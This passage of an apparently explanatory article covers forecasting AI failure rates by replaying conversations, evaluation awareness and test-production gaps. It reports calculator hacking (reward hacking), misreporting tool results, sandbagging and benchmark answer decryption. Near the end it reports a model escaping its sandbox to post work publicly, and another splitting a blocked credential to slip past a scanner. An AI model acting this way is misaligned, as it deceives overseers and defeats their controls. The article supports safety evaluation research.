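| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Replay was much better when the rate changed a lot, but no better when it changed little. Developers can't tell before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so the 92% figure overstates how much they can trust a given forecast. Replay may still be good enough, since developers don't need to predict a change as small as 5.0 to 5.5 per 100,000.

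Three of the baseline's six errors on large changes also come from ties on extremism. The challenging prompts on that topic produced no failures in any model, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay predicts 9 of 10 large changes correctly and the baseline predicts 7 of 10.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error is 1.5-fold and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show the range.

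| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted a threefold increase. The last two forecasts were below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose.

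A developer could also assume, without any new testing, that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would be more accurate, and they report that the data don't support the prediction.

A few common failures largely determine that average. Replay's success with tool results almost exactly offsets its large error on claims the model knew to be untrue, and its error on browser calculations accounts for most of the remaining shortfall. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay beat the no-change assumption on 8. Replay therefore improves most on that assumption when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer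 most needs a forecast.

Replay initially gave better forecasts of failure rates than challenging prompts did for 8 of 9 kinds of failure. This fell to 6 of 9 after the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the baseline. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Failure rates should have matched those in real use, because the model and the conversations were the same, but some differed greatly. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because the replay software generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed the software. If they are right, the biggest errors had little to do with users changing their habits.

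Failure rates in real use also change over time. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A forecast that is accurate one month can therefore be inaccurate the next.

### Why hard prompts forecast badly and still find failures

A new model can do better than an old one on a test of hard prompts and still fail more often in real use, because the failure rate in real use is an average over everything people ask, and hard prompts are a tiny part of that. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hard, and the old model fails on half of the hard requests. Per 100,000 requests, that makes 5 failures, and another 10 on ordinary requests bring the total to 15. The new model fails on only a quarter of the hard requests, which makes 2.5 failures, but it fails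 on twice as many ordinary ones, which adds 20. Its total is 22.5, which is 50% higher than the old model's, even though its failure rate on hard prompts is half as high.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.1. Its failure rate on challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, a fall that replay had forecast.

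Hard prompts are nevertheless a far more efficient way to find failures. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the challenging prompts in that category, compared with 38 of every 100,000 replies in real use. At those rates, testers would get about 159 failures to study from 1,000 hard prompts, but would need more than 400,000 ordinary replies to get as many. A targeted search may be the only practical way to find a severe failure before release if it occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and red-teaming and adversarial tests remain necessary.

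Hard prompts that exposed failures in an old model may no longer work on newer ones. The extremism prompts elicited no extremist content from four successive models, yet all four produced some in real use, at rates of up to 4.6 per 100,000. A developer who relied on these prompts would have missed a failure that occurs in ordinary conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more risky conversations and then correcting for it. If the sample includes risky conversations at 100 times their normal rate, each failure found in them counts as a hundredth of a failure in the forecast. This would make rare failures easier to measure, but only if someone already knows which kinds of conversation are likely to produce them.

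### Calculator hacking

The browser failure in the table above, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web, a form of reward hacking. OpenAI had no test for this before the release because nobody had anticipated the behaviour.

The researchers later ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the search would have exposed calculator hacking in advance. The old conversations didn't need to contain the failure, because the new model introduced it when writing its own replies. This is an advantage over checking a fixed list of prompts for a fixed list of failures. But it is a single success with a fairly common failure, and the researchers already knew what the search should find.

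Replay showed that calculator hacking existed, but then underestimated its frequency in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

The search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This result applies only to failures more common than roughly 1 in 35,000 replies. It also depends on the search detecting anything that appears at least ten times, and one past success isn't enough to show that it does.

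### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Five newer models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations.

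Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still useful. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would fail less often in 64% of cases, while guessing would be right in half. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, even though the conversations were years older than the model.

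Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so individual forecasts could be far off. Errors were much larger for failures involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about a tool's results. This is unsurprising because two thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error on such failures from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors grew most for concealed uncertainty, about threefold.

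Fifteen models from four developers also answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. Across those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

This agreement is surprising because the tests are so different. Petri generates long, dramatic scenarios about deception and sabotage, while WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A general safety trait may show up in both settings, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, so model age may explain part of the correlation.

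An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's models might favour them. The researchers repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they may edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and applied this method to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

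The imitation was poor at first. When a GPT-5.4 model was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4 could no longer tell the endings apart, though a more capable model might.

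### When the model recognises a test

Models may act differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This can make test results differ from behaviour in real use even when the requests and the judge are well chosen. An early study by Needham and colleagues (2025) gave nine models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to identify the tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also labelled transcripts as tests too often.

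A model's awareness that it is being tested can directly invalidate its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

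| Measure | Traditional tests | Replayed conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0% to 26.8% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The model can barely distinguish replayed conversations from live ones, but it easily identifies traditional tests. This awareness does not necessarily change the results of all those tests, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. Many of the features that gave the tests away were also harmless, such as exam-style questions.

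The rates also differ greatly between tests. The 26.8% is for a set of 15 tests of scheming, but nearly all of it came from one test in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. On that test, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time, while on eight of the others it never did. Evaluation awareness is therefore a plausible explanation for a surprising result on the sabotage test, but there is little direct evidence for it on those eight.

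Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity, which can reveal awareness that the model doesn't express. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed awareness linked to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

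The usual worry is that a model behaves well only because it knows someone is watching. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

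### Models that behaved worse in the test

In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex. All six models did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when tested. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

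The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. This is probably because a model on guard against planted instructions may treat a genuine warning as a trick.

Models may guess wrongly in cases that are harder anyway, so those figures alone don't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, and found that telling a model the correct purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, while telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. Telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference.

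Misunderstanding the purpose probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The overall success rate in the test was 46.1%, and it would have been about 15 points higher if every attempt had done as well as those in which the model guessed the purpose correctly. That would close the smallest gap but not the largest, though the models with the largest gaps also guessed wrongly most often. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and some of the real situations may have been easier.

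In December 2026 OpenAI drew on this study to report that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore a poor guide to how often models fail, but still somewhat useful for ranking them. The gap between test and production varied by 27 points across models, so two models that respect warnings equally often in real use could have test scores 27 points apart. A model's small lead in the test is therefore weak evidence that it will do better in production.

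### A failure that took an hour

Tests can also miss a failure because they end too soon. In July 2026 OpenAI gave details of the failures that its existing safety tests had missed in a long-running model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

In one case, staff had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but it tried to submit its work on GitHub, a public code site, as the contest's instructions ask entrants to do. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, blocked the submission. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its work publicly.

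Earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle. A half-hour safety test would have recorded no escape by this model either, making it seem as well contained as the earlier ones.

The escape happened during an internal evaluation that measured research ability and wasn't designed to check whether the model stayed in its sandbox. It shows a gap in what the earlier safety tests covered. Because OpenAI's post doesn't give the model's scores on those tests, the case doesn't show how far any score was from the rate in real use.

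Checking one action at a time can miss failures. When a scanner blocked a model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. Since every situation came from an incident someone had already noticed, the replay doesn't measure how well the monitor detects failures that nobody has seen before.
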